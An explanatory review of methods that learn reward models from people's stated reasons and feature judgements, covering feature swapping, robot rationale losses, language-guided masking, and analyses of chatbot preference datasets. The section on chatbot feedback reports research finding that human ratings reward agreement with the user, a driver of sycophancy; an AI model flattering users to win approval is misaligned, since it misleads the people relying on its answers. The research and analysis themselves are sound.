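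The comparison loss is still needed because feature answers don't show how a person would trade one feature for another. Someone who prefers green to brown and round to flat might choose either a flat green mushroom or a round brown one. The owner's answers about the laptop alone have the same limit, which *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) also describes.

### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

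"Pragmatic" refers to how people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If someone explains a choice by colour and shape, a listener may infer that weight didn't matter. Peng and colleagues have the learner make the same inference. It swaps the two items' values for the features the person didn't mention and assumes that she would still make the same choice.

In one example, a person chooses between two mushrooms with feature values (0, 1) and (10, 2). The person prefers the first mushroom and says the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, mattered most. The learner swaps the mushrooms' values for the second feature to get (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records a preference for (0, 2).

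This synthetic pair separates the two features without asking the person for another comparison. In the real pair, the preferred mushroom is lower on both features, so the person might dislike high values of the second. In the synthetic pair, the preferred mushroom is higher on the second feature, so that explanation no longer fits. If gradient descent starts from zero and uses both pairs equally, their effects on the second weight cancel out and it stays at zero.

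Each of the m unmentioned features can be swapped or left alone, which gives 2^m versions of the pair. One of these is the original, so 2^m − 1 are synthetic. If a person names one of the six mushroom features, a single answer produces 31 synthetic pairs. Some will be duplicates if the two mushrooms already share a value for an unmentioned feature.

The researchers considered a bolder version in which unmentioned features could take any value. With five such features, each with three values, this could turn one answer into 3^10 = 59,049 pairs. But it assumes that the features are irrelevant in general. The researchers chose swapping, which is more cautious because it assumes only that the features are irrelevant for these two mushrooms and their particular values.

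Swapping can still produce impossible items. In the paper's other task, a person chooses between flights described by eight features: arrival time before a meeting, longest stop, number of stops, price, and a separate feature for each airline (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest). If the person mentions only the price when comparing an American flight with a Delta one, swapping the "American" feature alone produces one flight with two airlines and another with none.

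### What the learning curves show

For the mushroom task, the researchers simulated people whose preferences depended on one, three or all six features, with two sets of weights for each. They measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the truly best mushrooms as the number of comparisons grew. The full method learned fastest in all three cases, and comparisons alone did worst. Feature comparisons without swapping, and swapping without feature comparisons, fell in between. The full method's advantage was largest when few features mattered, which makes sense because a person who cares about only one feature leaves five that can be swapped.

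It is less clear why swapping should help a person who cares about all six features, since there is nothing to swap if she names them all. Yet the researchers report that both parts of the method were useful for all three kinds of preference. One possible explanation is that they drew weights from −2 to 2, including 0, so some of the supposedly relevant features may have had no effect.

The simulated people always named exactly the features that mattered, so every unmentioned feature had a weight of zero and every synthetic label was correct. These experiments show how much the inference helps when it is true, but they couldn't test what happens when someone leaves out a feature that matters.

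The flight task is a better test because it uses descriptions that real people wrote for an earlier study, such as "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 sets of weights, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone, so incomplete or badly worded descriptions did not eliminate its benefits. But the full method also used feature comparisons, so its gain over comparisons alone doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

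### A false label from an honest answer

People may leave out a feature because it mattered less than the one they mentioned, even though it did matter. Suppose a person's weights for three features are 3, 2 and 2. She prefers (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and, when the learner asks what was important, names only the first feature. Her answer is honest, and she has picked the most important feature. The learner then makes three synthetic pairs:

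| Features swapped | Recorded as better | Recorded as worse | True rewards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (her real choice) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 7 and 0 | True |
| Second | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 5 and 2 | True |
| Third | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 5 and 2 | True |
| Second and third | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 3 and 4 | False |

The last label is false because the two features she left out together outweigh the one she named. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose the other item 73% of the time.

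Besides including one wrong label, the four pairs together make it look as if only the first feature matters. The item recorded as better has the second feature in two pairs and lacks it in the other two, and the same is true of the third feature. Training on the pairs equally, with all weights starting at zero, therefore leaves the weights for both features at zero. Real comparisons could correct this later, but each new answer of the same kind would add three more synthetic pairs that support the mistake.

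Basu and colleagues' formula supports a weaker conclusion from the same answer. With β at 1, a person with weights of 3, 2 and 2 would name the first feature 58% of the time, and a person with weights of 7, 0 and 0 would name it almost always. The answer is therefore about 1.7 times as likely under the second set of weights, which still leaves the true weights quite plausible. Basu and colleagues infer only that the features the person didn't name probably contributed less, whereas Peng and colleagues infer that they contributed nothing.

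The wording of the question also affects what the learner can infer from an omitted feature. Basu and colleagues ask for the single most responsible feature, so people following the instructions leave out the others. Peng and colleagues ask which features are important and allow several, so the learner can infer more from an omission. They chose not to ask which features were irrelevant, because they considered the question redundant and the list could be long. As a result, the learner can't distinguish a feature that had no effect from one that had a smaller effect or that the person forgot to mention.

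Before creating any labels, the learner could check the inference by asking her to choose between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). This pair swaps all the unmentioned features, which makes it the hardest case when every feature favours the chosen item, as here. If she prefers (1, 0, 0), the first feature outweighs the other two together, and all three labels are correct. If she doesn't, the learner knows that at least one of the unmentioned features matters. The check works only if her preferences are additive and somebody can produce the swapped items.

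### Thirty-six mushroom pickers

Peng and colleagues also ran a study with 36 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Twelve gave comparisons only, twelve added feature comparisons, and twelve added both feature comparisons and descriptions. Each person answered 30 questions. Rewards learned from the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

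The researchers showed participants six reward functions, trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, and asked them to answer accordingly rather than by their own tastes. Participants could read the relevant features off the screen. The study shows that people can answer this kind of question correctly, but not that they can identify the reasons for their own preferences, which is a separate and harder problem.

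Compared with the comparison-only group, people who gave feature comparisons found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), reported more frustration (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). Surprisingly, people who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). The researchers' explanation is that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them, but this group had to do both. Each group contained only twelve people, and no one tried more than one kind of question, so differences between the groups may have hidden the extra effort. The lack of a significant increase is therefore weak evidence that the full method takes no extra effort.

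### Questions about one feature when features interact

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an additive reward, and that some preferences don't break down into features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. The method also needs a known list of features and a way to match a person's words to it. Swapping is easy when mushrooms are described by a table of values, but it may be hard for text, where changing how toxic an answer is usually changes other things too.

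Conjunctive preferences cause a less obvious problem. If the robot arm's owner requires the cup to be both upright and far from the laptop, she will say she prefers upright to tilted and far to near. Someone who adds up the values of the two attributes would give the same answers, so the feature loss can't distinguish the two kinds of preference, and the model again learns a sum.

Asking which feature was most responsible doesn't help, because both were necessary. If she says "distance", the learner swaps uprightness between the two options and records that she prefers a far, tilted cup to a near, upright one, although both are unacceptable to her. If she names both features, the learner creates no false label, but it still can't represent the requirement that they occur together.

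Other interactions can make a question about one feature impossible to answer without knowing the values of other features. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone choosing an evening outfit prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they are different. Asking about one feature at a time works when an attribute is preferentially independent, meaning that the ranking of its values doesn't depend on the other attributes. For attributes that aren't independent, building a CP-net involves asking the person which other attributes affect the ranking and then asking for a separate ranking in each case. The outfit example requires four rankings of shirts, one for each combination of jacket and trousers.

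Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) do something similar with numerical rewards in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*. Their model adds up scores for small groups of attributes, and a group can include attributes that interact, such as distance and uprightness. Each question covers one whole group and holds fixed any outside attributes that share another group with its members. If uprightness also interacts with speed, the robot would ask about combinations of distance and uprightness at one stated speed and ignore everything else. The questions therefore stay short even when outcomes have many attributes. The researchers tested the approach on a problem with 26 variables. But somebody has to know which attributes interact before the questions begin, and a person who has never thought about it may not be able to say.

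### Later systems with a fixed list

Newer methods relax some of these assumptions but still start from a list of features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask people about features that matter only some of the time, and their approach requires many answers. Participants in their study answered 100 queries for each feature. They rated the learned feature higher after 50 queries than after 25, and the ratings then levelled off. People must still be able to interpret the base features.

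Merker and colleagues (2026) also assume a set of candidate features and an additive reward. They note that engineers can write the features by hand, learn them from data or have a language model propose them. Any of these methods could improve the list, but none guarantees that it includes the owner's reason. *CRED* (2026) learns from comparisons alone and tests its tabletop robot with four features: the length of the path and, counted separately, the number of points at which it passes over fruit, accessories and electronics. A reward model with only these features could not represent a person's preference that the arm stay away from a child.

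For chatbots, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) has a language model choose the reason. The model is given a pair of responses and the person's preference between them. It then picks from a list, for instance, the level of background knowledge that would lead a user to prefer that response. This saves the person from having to answer, but the reason recorded is the model's guess. If the preferred response is both simpler and shorter, a question about background knowledge directs the model towards simplicity, even if the person only wanted something short.

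## A robot that learned "red" instead of "large"

A robot that learns from camera images has no ready-made list of features to ask about. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead attach a rationale to each comparison, which is the person's reason for the preference in their own words. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the rationale to determine which part of the reward should explain the choice.

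The main experiments turn the size and colour example into a robot task. A simulated arm faces a large cube and a small cube, one red and one blue, and must pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. During training, the larger cube is always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. The researchers then swap the colours and check whether the reward model still gives a higher reward for choosing the larger cube.

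A program, rather than people, supplied the preferences and rationales. It paired recordings of the arm handling the larger cube with recordings of it handling the smaller one, and always marked the larger-cube recording as preferred. The rationale was always "the cube is larger". Every reward model also received a description of the task, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", so even the models given no rationales received the word "larger". Many of them still learned to rely on colour.

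### From a sentence to a direction

An existing language model, T5, turns the task description into a vector θ and the rationale into a vector ψ. A second network, the trajectory encoder, turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length. Training changes only the trajectory encoder. The reward is φ(τ)·θ.

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the rationale and a part at right angles to it:

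φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way, into an aligned reward r∥ and a remainder r⊥. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 0.5). The aligned reward is then the first number in φ, and the remainder is half the second. Here are two encoders that explain a preference for the large red cube:

| | Large red cube | Small blue cube | Difference |
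|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly colour:** φ | (0.5, 3) | (0, 0) | |
| Aligned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Size only:** φ | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | |
| Aligned reward | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remainder | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The total reward differs by 2 in both cases, so the comparison alone can't distinguish the two encoders. Suppose the mostly-colour encoder uses its first number for size and its second for redness. After the swap, it gives the large blue cube a reward of 0.5 and the small red one 1.5, so it ranks the wrong cube higher. The size-only encoder still gives the large cube a reward 2 higher than the small one's.

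ReCouPLe's training distinguishes between the two encoders with three losses. The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied only to the aligned reward. It is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47 for the mostly-colour encoder and −ln σ(2) = 0.13 for the size-only one.

The consistency loss limits how much the remainder can contribute to the preference, and comes in two variants. The equality variant squares the difference in the remainder, which gives 2.25 for the mostly-colour encoder and 0 for the size-only one. The inequality variant only encourages the aligned difference to be larger than the remainder's:

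−ln σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥) + the Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward.

The first term is 1.31 for the mostly-colour encoder and 0.13 for the size-only one. If size contributed 1.5 and colour 0.5, the term would be 0.31, so this variant allows some influence from colour.

The last loss, a regulariser, stops the encoder from putting the whole reward on the rationale's axis. It is

max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α),

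where α is the largest share the aligned reward may have and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With α at 0.5, the large red cube incurs no penalty under the size-only encoder, because its aligned reward is 2 out of 4. The remainder can therefore still hold information about the task, as long as it doesn't favour either trajectory in the pair.

### After the colours change

Hwang and colleagues compare ReCouPLe with two baselines that also train one model on several tasks. One ignores the rationales. The other adapts the method from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, adding a second Bradley–Terry loss that trains the encoder to give the preferred trajectory a higher value of φ·ψ. They also train a separate model for each task, without rationales.

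In one version of the experiment, the models received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers, and learned from 1,000 comparisons per task. In the other, they received camera images and learned from 500. The two-task runs combined picking with placing in the first version and picking with pushing in the second, so the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. These are the accuracies after the colour swap, averaged over tasks:

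| | Numbers, two tasks | Numbers, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Joint model, no rationales | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Joint model, added reason loss | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

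Before the swap, accuracy was at least 83% with images and, with one exception, at least 94% with numbers. An accuracy below 50% after the swap means the model mostly followed colour. The clearest case was the separate image model for pulling, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%.

ReCouPLe's advantage is large with images and with two tasks. But with numbers and four tasks, the equality variant beat the joint model without rationales by only 1.4 percentage points, and the inequality variant did worse than that model. All these results are averages over three random seeds, and some look noisy. For example, the baseline with the added reason loss scored 70.0% on pulling before the swap and 91.3% after it.

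The researchers also scored existing recordings with the learned rewards, then used the scored recordings to train robots to act in scenes with the colours swapped. Robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with either baseline's, most noticeably in picking and pulling. The pulling result is surprising because ReCouPLe's four-task rewards were less accurate for that task than both baselines'.

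### What breaks the tie

Even when told that size mattered, the robot still has to learn what "larger" looks like. T5 can place "larger" close to "bigger", but neither word is connected to the cubes until the trajectory encoder is trained, and within one task the encoder could connect "larger" with red. In the example, it could produce the same vectors, (2, 4) and (0, 4), by using redness for the first number. All three losses would be unchanged, and the model would fail after the swap. If this reasoning is right, rationales should not help with a single task, but Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

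If a second task has the opposite colours, a joint model without rationales can fit both tasks perfectly using colour alone, because the task description determines which colour to prefer. Suppose that θ is (1, 0.5) for picking and (1, −0.5) for placing, and that the encoder represents a red cube as (0, 4) and a blue one as (0, 0). Red then scores 2 higher than blue when picking and 2 lower when placing.

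ReCouPLe's equality loss rules this out, since the whole preference is in the remainder. Moving redness onto the rationale's axis doesn't work either, because both task descriptions have the same first number. The reward for red would rise in both tasks, which is wrong for placing. Size gives the right answer in both tasks.

The encoder could still use colour, because it can detect from the trajectory whether the arm is picking or placing. It could learn "red when picking, blue when placing" and encode that rule on the rationale's axis. The rule is more complicated than "larger", and training probably tends not to produce it, but the method doesn't prevent it. This might be one reason why the equality variant reached only 70.7% on picking in the two-task image experiment.

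If this account is right, the meaning of the sentence hardly matters in the cube experiments. The sentence mainly marks all the comparisons as having the same reason. A false sentence such as "the cube is heavier" might have worked about as well, provided its vector overlapped with the task descriptions in a similar way. The wording would matter more if people gave different reasons in different tasks. If they said "it is red" for picking and "it is blue" for placing, there would be two axes, and colour could explain the choices on each.

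The published results only partly separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the varied colours. With images and four tasks, training one model on all the tasks raised accuracy from 32.3% to 70.5% without rationales, and ReCouPLe raised it by another 28 points. With images and two tasks, training one model on both tasks added only 3 points, while ReCouPLe's equality variant added 43. *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop version by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, notes that more varied tasks helped every method, including the baselines.

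Ablations, which remove parts of the method, show that adding rationales isn't enough. Without the consistency loss, accuracy with numbers fell from 87.2% to 72.6% for two tasks and from 87.8% to 74.5% for four. Removing the regulariser as well made little difference. These reduced versions still learned from every rationale, yet with four tasks they did worse than the joint model that had none. This makes sense because r∥ is φ·ψ multiplied by a constant for each task and rationale, so the reason loss alone is very similar to the baseline's added loss.

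The gain in the cube experiments comes mainly from requiring one shared direction to explain every choice. The rationale supplies that direction, and the varied colours make redness a poor fit for it. Two more experiments could test this. If the rationale's wording has little effect by itself, the robot should fail to learn size from true rationales when the larger cube is red in every task, but should learn it from an arbitrary sentence when the colours vary.

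### Reasons that vary, or leave something out

Real people would word their reasons differently and often give none. When the researchers replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", the equality variant's accuracy after the swap rose from 82.0% to 86.7% on picking and from 94.0% to 96.7% on placing. This shows the method doesn't depend on exact wording, though all the paraphrases expressed the same correct reason.

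The equality variant still reached 78.3% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons had rationales. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 54.0% for a separate model, but the joint model without rationales, at 60.0%, is a fairer baseline. Since every rationale in this test was the same sentence, leaving out three quarters of them may have removed little information.

A harder test used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves a puck to a goal, sometimes around a wall. The true reward is a sum of components, such as keeping a firm grip and getting closer to the goal. For each pair of trajectories, a program labelled the one with the higher total reward as preferred, then randomly picked one component as the reason, favouring those that contributed most. The formula for picking the reason is close to the one Basu and colleagues used for feature answers.

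These rationales can be incomplete because the program names only one component even when several contributed. The equality variant then pushes the contribution of the others towards zero, which is the same mistake as swapping unmentioned features in the mushroom example. The inequality variant is weaker, but it still pushes the named component to outweigh the others combined.

The researchers trained on three Meta-World tasks and tested on a fourth, picking up and placing the puck with no wall. The equality variant predicted 66.3% of preferences correctly and the inequality variant 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for the baseline without rationales and 55.3% for the baseline with the added reason loss. The test set had only 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 points for a single model, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain. On the training task of pushing the puck past a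 wall, both variants were less accurate than the baselines.

Hwang and colleagues report that robots trained on the learned reward for the new task succeeded up to twice as often as the baselines. Accuracy on preferences also correlated closely with success in the Meta-World tasks (0.92). Accuracy predicted success much less well in Tien and colleagues' study, where the test pairs had the same confounds as the training data.

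The workshop version held out a different task, pushing the puck with no wall. Accuracy on that task was 32.8% without rationales, 69.5% with the added reason loss, and 78.9% with the inequality variant. Adding the reason loss produced most of the gain, though it had almost no effect in the later experiment. How well rationales transfer may therefore depend a lot on which tasks the model has already learned.

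Another Meta-World test confounded good behaviour with background colour. In one task, preferred trajectories had a blue background and rejected ones a grey one, and in the other task the colours were reversed. After the colours were swapped, the joint model without rationales scored 36.7% and 22.7% on the two tasks, and the inequality variant scored 79.3% and 90.0%. This is ReCouPLe's most convincing result, because the reasons varied and the baseline clearly did poorly even though the colours changed between tasks. But because the confound again differed between tasks, the test still doesn't show what rationales could do without that variation.

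None of these experiments tested deliberately wrong rationales or vague ones such as "it looks better". Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume rationales are available and reliable.

### Using a language model to interpret the reason

A language model can work out what "larger" refers to so that the learner doesn't have to. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to learning from demonstrations. (Minyoung Hwang led this work, and Minjune Hwang led ReCouPLe.) The robot arm carries a coffee mug near a laptop and a person, and receives 19 numbers describing its hand and the surrounding objects. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks the positions of the hand and laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant.

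Training then changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises any resulting change in the reward. For example, if moving the person changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.6, the penalty is proportional to 0.4. This can resolve the ambiguity within a single task, because the language model can identify which numbers describe the laptop. If ReCouPLe's cubes came with labelled numbers for size and colour, the same approach could rule out colour even if the larger cube were always red. It wouldn't work directly on camera images, which have no separate number for colour.

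In simulation, a model that received the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's. A penalty is safer because the model can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant. On a real arm, with demonstrations from two experts, the trajectories Masked IRL chose fell short of the best available reward by 44.8% less than those chosen with the simpler model.

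Minyoung Hwang and colleagues also tested vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". They gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points, and asked it what the person had meant. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, "Stay away" probably refers to the laptop. GPT-5 included the right meaning among its answers 76.4% of the time. After this step, 70.5% of the numbers marked as relevant were relevant, up from 53.1%. The share of relevant numbers that the mask kept fell from 91.0% to 88.2%.

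The tests covered only six simple preferences, and the researchers trained the reward models on the most accurate of GPT-5's five rounds of answers, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The approach also can't resolve every confound. If the path avoids both the laptop and the person, neither the motion nor the words "Stay away" can show which one mattered.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine speech with physical corrections. A language model reads what the person said, along with the feature changes that their push caused. It decides which features the person meant, suggests a change μ to each weight, and estimates how specific the words were. The update for each feature is

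new weight = old weight + (s·Δφ + μ) / (Λs + 1),

where s is the uncertainty of the language model's suggestion and Λ is the resistance of the old weight to change. Λ is low for features the person meant and high for the rest.

The push moved the cup 0.5 farther from the laptop but also changed its closeness to the table by −0.3. Suppose the language model outputs an increase of 1 in the laptop weight, and Λ is 1 for the laptop. If the owner says "keep away from the laptop" and s is 0.25, the weight rises by 0.9, mostly because of her words. If she only says "stay away" and s is 4, the weight rises by 0.6, and the push has more influence. The table weight barely changes in either case if its Λ is 100 and the language model outputs no change to it.

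Identifying the relevant feature may not account for most of QuickLAP's benefit. In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone, 0.100 when the language model only selected the relevant features, and 0.044 when it also suggested how much to change the weights. Selecting features helped more in a driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, where it reduced the error from 0.594 to 0.303, but the full method reduced it further, to 0.076. So part of the improvement comes from the language model's guess about the right weights, rather than from working out which feature an ambiguous push was meant to correct.

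In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had lower error than pushes alone (p = 0.040) and than a version that updated the weights only from the language model's suggestions (p = 0.015). In simulation, the language-only version had done about as well as the full method. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to how people spoke. The simulated users named what they wanted to avoid, whereas real users often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to a single feature. The researchers also showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the study did not test whether people could explain their own preferences.

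QuickLAP still needs a list that includes the feature the person means. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to edit the list when a feature is missing. It argues that language models suit this job because they make reasonable predictions about the preferences people share. Those predictions could mislead the robot when an owner's concern is unusual, as with the heirloom bowl.

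## What seven datasets of human feedback on chatbots reward

In the cube experiments, the researchers chose which attributes varied and knew which one mattered. Comparisons of chatbot answers are much less controlled. Suppose a woman asks whether she should lend her savings to a friend, and a website shows her two answers. One is long, has headings and bullet points, and warmly supports the idea. The other advises against it in three plain sentences. She picks the long one, perhaps because of its advice, length, format, tone, or agreement with her. Even with only these five attributes, the counting argument leaves 31 of the 32 possible lists. Real answers differ in many more ways, and sometimes one chatbot answers the question while the other refuses.

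Companies train reward models on large numbers of such choices. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 160,000 pairs. Researchers can't ask most of the people who made these choices for their reasons, so they look for attributes that predict which answer people chose.

### Naming the attributes in advance

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 attributes, including politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. It recorded +1 if answer A had more of the attribute, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted the weights of all the attributes together by logistic regression, which amounts to a Bradley–Terry model with named features.

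The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No attribute changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so even the strongest would raise an otherwise equivalent answer's win rate only from 50% to about 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest attributes, and truthfulness also helped. The paper concludes that human feedback probably contributes to sycophancy, which it defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways.

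Agreement with beliefs the user had stated was hard to separate from agreement with beliefs the user had only implied. As with size and colour, raising one weight and lowering the other fitted the data about as well, so the two estimates were negatively correlated. Sharma and colleagues therefore report the combined effect. To see how much a missing attribute might matter, they also removed each attribute in turn and refitted the rest. The weights changed somewhat, but the overall pattern held. This is reassuring if the attributes missing from the list are similar to the 23 on it, which were generated by another language model, Claude 2.

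The high accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because some of the attributes, such as "better written" and "relevant", are close to judgements of quality. They help predict which answer won without showing what made it good.

### Finding the attributes in the data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds recurring differences between answers without a preset list of features. It describes these differences in words, then tests which ones predict people's choices.

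It first uses a language model to turn each answer into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting B's embedding from A's gives 1,536 differences, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, converts these differences into features that are easier to interpret. It computes 32 feature values, sets all but about four per pair to zero on average, and approximates the original differences from the rest. Because each pair is described by so few features, each feature tends to represent a difference that occurs in many pairs.

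A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does. For the answers about lending money, a formatting feature might be +2 because A has more headings and lists, and a warnings feature might be −1.5 because B has more warnings. A feature that doesn't distinguish the answers has a value of zero.

At this stage the features have no names. For each one, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs better fits each description. WIMHF keeps the description whose judgements correlate best with the feature's values, and discards the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

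About 20 of the 32 features remained in a typical dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, which accounts for about a ninth of the variation in a feature's values. The descriptions are therefore rough labels, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on one.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and a feature such as "gives examples" would otherwise get credit for length. But length is the only attribute that this regression holds fixed. Sharma and colleagues fitted all their attributes together, whereas here a feature can get credit for any other feature that accompanies it. In a separate check, Movva and colleagues fitted the ten strongest features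 of each of five datasets together, and at least 43 of the 50 remained significant.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

WIMHF's first two steps identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features that differ between the answers in a pair, without using people's choices. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer people chose. If the two answers to each question both reflect secular values or both reflect traditional ones, the dataset can't measure which values people prefer, however many people take part.

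It also can't separate two attributes that always vary together, such as headings and bullet points that only appear together. The sparse autoencoder doesn't solve this, since its training wouldn't favor learning a separate feature for each. One of its features for LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot answers, has the description "uses Markdown-style formatting: headings, lists, bold", which covers at least three attributes. LMArena voters liked this feature, but we can't tell from its weight which of the three they liked. Another feature, for answers without lists or multiple options, also had a positive estimate, which weakly suggests that lists weren't the main thing voters liked.

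Using only 32 features may also merge attributes that the data could separate. Increasing the number to 128 raised the count of distinct features in one dataset from 24 to 72 but did not improve predictions.

How the answers were produced largely determines what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differ more in subject matter, such as luxury or budget travel. The most practical use of the method seems to be checking how the answers differ before paying people to choose among them.

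### What people chose

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. One of them, from Reddit, compares comments written by people and uses upvotes as preferences. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

The table gives the strongest positive and the strongest negative feature in each dataset (HH-RLHF has ties). The numbers are percentage-point changes in win rate, with the difference in length held constant.

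| Dataset | Strongest positive | Strongest negative |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
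| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply with little substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Very short answer (−34) |

These changes compare pairs in which A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does, so a change of −31 means that the refusing answer wins about 35% of the time. Markdown's +19 corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. On the same scale as these changes, the largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression would be about 12 points, though that regression also held the other attributes fixed.

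Some estimates are puzzling. On Reddit, concise advice gained 31 points and "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gained 29, supposedly after controlling for length. Both features may partly reflect something else, such as whether the commenter took the question seriously.

The researchers measured how well the features predict people's choices using AUC, the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Over five datasets, WIMHF's features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained directly on the text averaged 0.766. A few readable features therefore achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. WIMHF's features also match annotators' written explanations more often than randomly chosen features do.

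The gap between the features and the reward model varies widely across datasets. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, but on HH-RLHF, the features scored only 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. WIMHF's list of features for HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of what predicts people's choices, and could be misleading about why they chose as they did.

### Datasets that contradict one another

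LMArena voters strongly disliked refusals, while the people who labelled HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred answers that did not help with harmful requests. To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each of the five main datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. Criticism and warnings about harm did well on Reddit and badly on Community Alignment.

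Companies often train on mixtures of such datasets, so these reversals matter in practice. But they could occur even if different groups want the same things. A joke on Reddit may come from a witty commenter, whereas a joke in HH-RLHF may come from a chatbot that failed to understand the question. If so, both groups could like good jokes and dislike bad answers, and the weight for "joke" would still change sign.

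Averages also hide disagreement within a dataset. The strongest preference in Community Alignment is for lists over prose, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer prose. A reward model with a single weight for lists will mispredict these annotators' preferences, however well it fits the group.

LMArena voters' dislike of refusals looks more straightforward. In the pairs with the highest values on this feature, one answer refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They also disliked answers that avoided sexual content (−14). This effect persisted when the researchers controlled for refusal and when they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, which suggests it is a separate preference.

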